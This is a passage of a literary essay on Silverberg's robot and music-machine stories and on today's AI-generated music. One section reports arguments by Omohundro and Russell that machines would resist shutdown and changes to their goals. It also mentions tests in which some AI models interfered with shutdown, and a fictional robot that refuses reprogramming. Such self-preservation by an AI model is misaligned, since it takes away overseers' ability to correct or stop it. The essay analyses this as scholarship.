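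Sledge deliberately made his machines impossible to correct, whereas Joey does this to Bismarck by accident. Sledge had a serious reason, since if an owner can correct a machine, a bad owner can misuse it. The obliging robot in Silverberg's "Ozymandias", which describes an ancient weapon to a colonel, is an example of what Sledge feared. But his solution assumed that he had written the Directive correctly the first time.

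Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, an essay on robot stories, contrasts Williamson's humanoids with older robots that set out to destroy their makers, and finds the humanoids' eagerness to help a subtler threat. Stoddard's appreciation of Williamson's story, a 2018 entry in the Prometheus Hall of Fame, treats it as a reply to earlier fiction about benevolent robots. "The Iron Chancellor" fits into the same exchange, whether or not Silverberg had Williamson in mind.

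"The Twonky" (1942), published under the name Lewis Padgett, is closer in scale to Silverberg's story, as both concern one machine in one house. SF Magazines' *Astounding Science-Fiction v30n01, September 1942*, a review of the issue it appeared in, credits the story to Henry Kuttner and his wife, C. L. Moore. A dazed workman from another time wanders into a radio factory and builds a twonky, the only product he knows how to make, in the shape of a console radio. Kerry Westerfield, a university teacher, buys it. The machine lights his cigarettes and washes his dishes, but it also pours away his second cup of coffee, sobers him up with a ray after fourteen brandies, and decides which books he may read, allowing Chaucer but not *Alice in Wonderland*. Kerry calls it "a Hitler", much as Joey names his robot after Bismarck.

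The twonky goes further than Silverberg's robot. It blocks Kerry's mind so that he can no longer understand a passage about individualism. When a friend hints at wrecking it, it makes him forget that anything is wrong. Kerry's wife attacks it with a hatchet, and it destroys her and then Kerry, noting that the subject was "basically unsuitable". Soon afterwards a young couple rents the house and admires the radio.

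Silverberg (1968) reprinted the story in *Men and Machines* and commented that a twonky must have been a delight in its own age, and that it harmed only people who did not understand it. This is a generous view of a machine that erases initiative and kills those it cannot adjust. Kerry's friend, a psychologist, suspects that it was made to keep citizens in line. If so, it works as well in Kerry's living room as it did in its own age, and only the society around it has changed.

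Kuttner also wrote comic stories about Gallegher, an inventor who does his best work drunk and cannot remember it when sober. In "The Proud Robot" (1943), he has to work out why he built a vain robot that would rather admire itself in a mirror than take orders. He eventually learns that he wanted it to open beer cans. Like the Carmichaels, he is stuck with a machine whose purpose no longer matches what he wants, but the humor comes from his ignorance and he suffers no great harm.

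Robert Sheckley's AAA Ace stories, which *Galaxy* began publishing in 1954, are closer to Silverberg's in tone and were written for the same editor. Their heroes, Gregor and Arnold, run a struggling business that makes planets fit for settlers, and their equipment regularly works against them. In "The Laxian Key" they acquire a machine that produces an endless supply of grey powder and cannot work out how to turn it off. In "The Lifeboat Mutiny" an intelligent boat mistakes them for the aliens it was built to protect, chills the cabin to suit that race and refuses to take them home through what it thinks is enemy territory. They escape by pretending to be dead so that the boat will bury them at sea. Carmichael tries something similar when he announces that he has reached his target weight, but his robot has no record of a target.

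Silverberg could therefore borrow the courteous jailer, the machine that rations pleasures, and the household gadget that gets out of hand. His main addition is that the robot stops obeying halfway through the story. The humanoids and the twonky are beyond their owners' control from the start, while the Carmichaels live for three days with a robot that nags and interferes but still obeys. Readers can therefore compare how the same machine performs the same task in the same house with and without its obedience. Silverberg's robot also has a much smaller aim. It takes over a man's life to supervise his meals, whereas the humanoids want to protect everyone on every world.

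### The later argument about off switches

Fifty years after the story, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that a capable machine would tend to resist being switched off, whatever its goal, unless its designers took special care. His example was a robot built only to play chess. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, makes the same point in *Human Compatible* (2019) with a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if it is switched off. Either machine could resist without a fear of death or an instinct for survival, because it only has to work out that being off would prevent it from finishing its task. Bismarck gives Carmichael the same reason.

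Omohundro also expects such machines to protect their goals from alteration, since a machine with a new goal will no longer pursue the old one. Bismarck's second refusal, about its circuits, follows this pattern. But the machines in Omohundro's and Russell's arguments are undamaged, while Bismarck resists only after a boy with a wrench causes the short circuit. In working order, it already dislikes the idea of reprogramming and says so, but its obedience filters keep it from acting on that dislike. Silverberg assumes that engineers have solved the problem Omohundro describes, as long as the filters work.

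The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow thinks the general argument, that almost any goal would give a machine a reason to stay on, is too strong. In "Instrumental Divergence" (2024), he uses decision theory to ask how an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to behave. He finds a tendency to preserve those desires and to keep later choices open, but no general tendency towards self-preservation. His result matters less for Bismarck, whose goal is not random and requires it to be on at every mealtime. In tests of current AI systems, some models have at times interfered with attempts to shut them down, though the results depend heavily on the task and the instructions.

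Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. Such a machine would treat an order to shut down as evidence that it was doing something wrong, and so would have a reason to comply. Bismarck, which has no such doubts, has just detected Carmichael's six-course lunch and takes his wish to end the diet as further proof that he cannot be trusted with food.

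## "The Macauley Circuit": a machine that composes music

The machine in "The Macauley Circuit" is a wall-sized synthesizer that plays whatever its tapes specify. Unlike Bismarck, it does not resist people, and a man can stop it by throwing a paperweight into the works. It threatens people only because it can do their jobs. Performers, interpreters and composers all face replacement in the story, which filled nine pages of the magazine, according to FantLab's *Fantastic Universe, August 1956*.

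The revised text of 1968 is set in about 2270. The unnamed narrator is a senior interpreter, who decides how the synthesizer performs a written piece. He tells some "gentlemen", who seem to be judging him, why he destroyed a technician's diagram.

### The pianist

The synthesizer replaced human performers long before the story opens. Gregor Kolfmann, once a famous concert pianist and now eighty or ninety, bursts into the studio in ragged clothes, carrying a club to smash the synthesizer. Macauley, a young technician who has just brought the narrator a new circuit, easily takes the club away. Kolfmann says that for years some people still preferred to watch a man play. Then others began calling them reactionaries, and his bookings stopped. He tried teaching, but his few pupils treated the piano as an antique.

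The narrator offers Kolfmann a job, which he takes as a bribe. The narrator then plays him a viola concerto so difficult that a human player would need "three hands and a prehensile nose". The concerto is a good case for the synthesizer, because no violist could have played it and so none has lost work to the machine. Kolfmann cannot reconcile this with his hatred of the synthesizer. He calls the narrator a devil and leaves.

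The narrator then tries a trick. His technicians identify Kolfmann's piano teacher, Gotthard Kellerman, who died nearly sixty years earlier, and find a recording of a talk he gave in 2187 on pedal technique. They split it into phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, and use the synthesizer to build a new speech in his voice. The imitation Kellerman addresses Kolfmann by his first name, reminds him that techniques must change although art does not, and recommends the synthesizer. Kolfmann soon realises how they made the speech and calls the trick silly and theatrical, but it shakes him, and he agrees to learn the new instrument. Since he already knows the speech is fake, the deception alone cannot have persuaded him. The concerto had probably already weakened his objections, and the familiar voice made it easier to give them up.

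A few weeks later Kolfmann returns looking twenty years younger, with tapes of Chopin, Bach and Mozart. He has become an expert in ultrasonics, tones too high to hear that audiences in the story can still feel, and has mastered subtleties that took the narrator fifteen years to learn. Kolfmann, who lost his living as a performer, has become a great interpreter, and his Chopin almost makes the narrator cry.

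### The diagram

Macauley's circuit would do away with interpreters too. A user would take a moment to set what Macauley calls the "esthetic coordinates", and the synthesizer would do the rest. While Kolfmann's Bach is playing, the narrator realises that the circuit could do everything the old man has just learned, and do it better. He decides to hide the diagram until Kolfmann dies, then publish it and retire into obscurity.

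During the Mozart he looks at the diagram again, imagines an extra wire or two, and sees that the machine could also compose. He tears up the diagram and throws the paperweight, and the music breaks off in the middle of a high C.

This achieves nothing, because Macauley redraws the diagram. The narrator seems to have understood that the paper was not the real problem, since he says twice that he would have put Macauley in the incinerator as well if he had grasped the danger in time. Even killing Macauley might only have delayed the invention, because a technician named Kennedy had nearly produced the same circuit in 2261, and young technicians had tinkered with Kennedy's design for fun ever since. Kennedy disappeared about a year after his attempt, and Silverberg never explains why.

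### Real music machines in 1955 and 1956

In a later note, reproduced on the online book catalogue Fantastic Fiction, Silverberg says that when he wrote the story in June 1955, "musical synthesizers existed only in the pages of science fiction". He was slightly wrong, as the American electronics company RCA had publicly demonstrated its Electronic Music Synthesizer at the start of that year. Harry Olson and Herbert Belar, the engineers who built it, controlled the pitch, loudness and tone colour of each note by punching holes in a roll of paper. Their machine took up much of a room, like the one in the story. Its successor went to Columbia, Silverberg's old university, in the late 1950s.

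Silverberg gave his machine the same name as RCA's, so he may have seen a news report about it and forgotten, though he does not mention one. The real synthesizer also makes the narrator's job more plausible, because somebody had to decide how every note should sound.

Composing machines arrived around the time the story was published. In July 1956 Martin Klein and Douglas Bolitho presented "Push-Button Bertha", a popular song whose tune they had generated on a Datatron computer. They derived rules from current hits, and the computer tested random notes against those rules. Jack Owens, a songwriter, wrote the words. In August, a string quartet performed part of the *Illiac Suite*, which Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson had produced on a computer at the University of Illinois. Their program also generated random notes and discarded those that broke its rules. In the early movements, the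 rules came from traditional counterpoint, the craft of combining melodies.

The simplest of these machines was a circuit for the GENIAC, the mail-order kit that *Galaxy* advertised. Sowa explains its design in *A Machine to Compose Music*, a pamphlet that came with later kits. He took tunes that used only five notes, C to G, from piano books for beginners and counted how often each note followed each other note. He kept a separate count for each of the four beats in a bar, because a note that often follows C on the second beat may rarely follow it on the fourth. He used these counts to draw a chart that allowed one or two likely next notes at every point.

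Where there were two possible next notes, the user tossed a coin. If a bar began with C, for example, heads meant holding the C for a second beat. Another head gave E on the third beat, a tail gave C on the fourth, and the next bar had to begin with D. The user set the switches to show the last note, the beat and the result of the toss, and a bulb lit up under the next note. With at most two choices on each of four beats, no more than sixteen different bars could follow any note. The design won the 1956 GENIAC competition, and one of its melodies appeared in an advertisement in *Scientific American* that September.

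In the story, machines perform music for generations before anyone works out how to make them compose it. In 1956, people got computers to compose, but musicians still had to play the results. Rules and random numbers were enough to produce a tune, while a convincing imitation of a violin was much harder to build.

### The closing argument

The narrator ends by telling the gentlemen that they are all obsolete. His reasoning has five steps:

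1. Art is a function of intelligent beings.
2. The synthesizer, with the modified circuit, can compose original music, which is an artistic act.
3. So the machine is an intelligent being.
4. It is also "a lot stronger and smarter than we are".
5. So it is our successor, and we are obsolete.

Moments before he destroyed the diagram, the narrator had worded the first step differently, calling art "a function of human beings". If only humans can make art, no machine can be an artist, however beautiful the music it composes. That conclusion is more comforting, though it would have been little help to Kolfmann, because a definition would not have won him any bookings. Changing "human" to "intelligent" allows a machine to be an artist and lets the narrator infer a mind from its music, but he gives no reason for the change. Both phrases come from the 1968 text, so Silverberg may have worded the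 argument differently in 1956.

The second step is also doubtful, since the narrator never hears any music the machine has composed. He has only a diagram and his own idea of how to alter it. Even if he is right that it would produce original music, Sowa's GENIAC produced original melodies too, and hardly anyone would call its six switches and few light bulbs an intelligent being. Either the GENIAC's melodies are not art, or a thing without intelligence can produce art, perhaps because the intelligence belongs to its designer. If the intelligence is the designer's, Macauley has as good a claim to the synthesizer's symphonies as the synthesizer has.

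Silverberg did not accept the argument as it stands either. In his headnote to the story in *Men and Machines*, he writes that computers already translate, write poems and compose, but "in a mindless, mechanical way", by following their designers' instructions very fast. He worries about a machine with some originality. He thinks computers able to write their own programs would be almost the same as computers that think. Computers now routinely write programs, and people still argue about whether they think, so his test was less decisive than he expected.

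His appeal to originality repairs part of the argument, but "original" has two meanings. In the weak sense, a tune is original if nobody has written it before, and choosing notes by coin toss can produce one. Beethoven was original in a stronger sense, because he changed what other composers thought a symphony could be. The narrator needs the stronger sense to show that the machine has a mind, and an extra wire or two is little reason to expect that kind of originality.

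The fourth step does not fit the story's events. The synthesizer cannot move, and the narrator has just disabled it with a paperweight. It may be better than people at music, but he gives no evidence that it is good at anything else.

Losing a job to a machine does not make a person obsolete, as Kolfmann's second career shows. People also listen to music, and the synthesizer does not replace them as listeners. But the narrator has good reason to fear for musicians' livelihoods. He expects interpreters like himself to be worth "a credit a hundred", and Kolfmann has no further job to move to once machines can interpret and compose.

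### A witness with something to lose

The narrator is defending himself before people who may "stick me away", and the circuit threatens his own job. He called Kolfmann an old reactionary when machines had put only pianists out of work, but now he asks his listeners not to call him one. He insists that he first hid the diagram out of "sheer kindheartedness", though he also faked a dead teacher's voice to win an argument.

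The narrator is also inconsistent about Macauley. He suggests that Macauley may not have realised the circuit could compose, but Macauley was just starting to explain what it could do "with minor modifications" when Kolfmann interrupted. The narrator admits that if he had heard the rest, he would have burned the circuit and its inventor on the spot.

He says that he had already accepted losing his job, and that he destroyed the diagram only when he saw a threat to composers, though he was not one himself. This counts in his favour, because if he cared only about his salary, he had reason enough to destroy it earlier. But his listeners have only his word for this, and his motives do not affect whether his argument is sound.

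### Machine-made music in 2026

Services such as Suno and Udio now produce a song, with vocals, from a short written description. Belfiore (2026) reports in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* that in July 2026 AI-generated tracks passed half of the daily uploads to Deezer, a French streaming service, for the first time. Wendel (2026) writes in a company press release, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, that by October Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 AI-generated tracks a day.

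People listen to very little AI-generated music. Fully AI-generated tracks account for 1 to 3 percent of streams on Deezer, and the company found that up to 85 percent of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent, usually meaning that someone used software to play the tracks and collect royalties. At that rate of fraud, genuine listening would be less than half a percent of all streams. Deezer keeps these tracks out of its recommendations, which reduces their streams, so they may have a larger audience on other services. Deezer also sells its detection software, so it benefits if the music industry thinks the problem is serious.

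Many listeners come across AI-generated music without knowing it. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74 percent of streaming users believed their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer that October, nearly 57 percent had at least one such track, though one track is a small part of a large library.

Experiments also suggest that listeners find it hard to tell AI music from human music. In *Echoes of Humanity* (2025), researchers played people one song by a human and one by AI. Listeners did no better than guessing when the pairs were chosen at random, but they improved when the two songs were similar. Deezer's 2025 test used two AI songs and one real one, and 97 percent of people failed it. If passing meant labelling all three correctly, someone tossing a coin would pass one time in eight, so these listeners did worse than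 chance. Something in those particular songs probably misled them, which makes the figure a poor guide to music in general.

*Mathematical Foundations of Polyphonic Music Generation via Structural Inductive Bias* (2026) describes a test closer to the story, in which listeners compared a machine's piece with one by Beethoven. Of twenty listeners with at least eleven years of training, nine thought the Beethoven was the human piece, nine chose the machine's, and two were unsure. The paper concludes that even experts cannot tell them apart, but the group is too small to show that. A group of musicians who could each pick out the Beethoven two times in three would still do this badly about one time in nine.

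Even a larger test of this kind would not establish the narrator's second step. *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) points out that such tests do not distinguish music that passes for human from music that succeeds as art, and that they reward imitation over creativity. A machine could fool every listener with a competent copy of Beethoven's style and still not be original in the stronger sense.

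The evidence on musicians' work is weaker. In the survey of 9,000 people in eight countries that Wendel describes, 69 percent thought fully AI-generated music threatened artists' livelihoods. A study for CISAC, an international body of societies that collect royalties for creators, forecast that nearly a quarter of creators' revenues, or as much as €4 billion, could be at risk by 2028, though CISAC has a stake in the question. Because the survey measured opinion and the study forecast possible losses, neither shows how many musicians have already lost work, as Kolfmann did.

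### What Silverberg got right

Silverberg expected the story to look quaint. In the note on Fantastic Fiction, he recalls that an electronic publisher put it online in 1997 and that it was one of the site's three best sellers over the next year. He also chose it for *Phases of the Moon*, a selection from six decades of his work, though Subterranean Press's page for the book places it among the "early efforts" rather than the classics.

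His best predictions concern what the machines can do. Software can now imitate a dead person's voice from a recording, much as the technicians imitate Kellerman's. Macauley's "esthetic coordinates" resemble the written description a user gives a song generator, because in both cases a person quickly chooses the style and the machine does the rest. Fantasy Literature's review raises a question that listeners now face, which is how much a human being has to contribute for such music to count as art. In Wendel's survey, 45 percent would accept a favourite artist using AI to produce, mix or master a track, but 54 percent would not accept a full track made with little human involvement.

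Silverberg was wrong about the date by more than two centuries. He was also wrong about the hardware, which no longer fills a wall, and about ultrasonics, which never caught on. He expected audiences to give up live performers and look down on anyone who did not, but concerts still sell, and many people disapprove of machine-made music. In the same survey, 60 percent wanted fully AI-generated tracks kept out of the major charts. Deezer has announced that, before the end of 2026, it will add a setting that lets users remove such tracks from search results.
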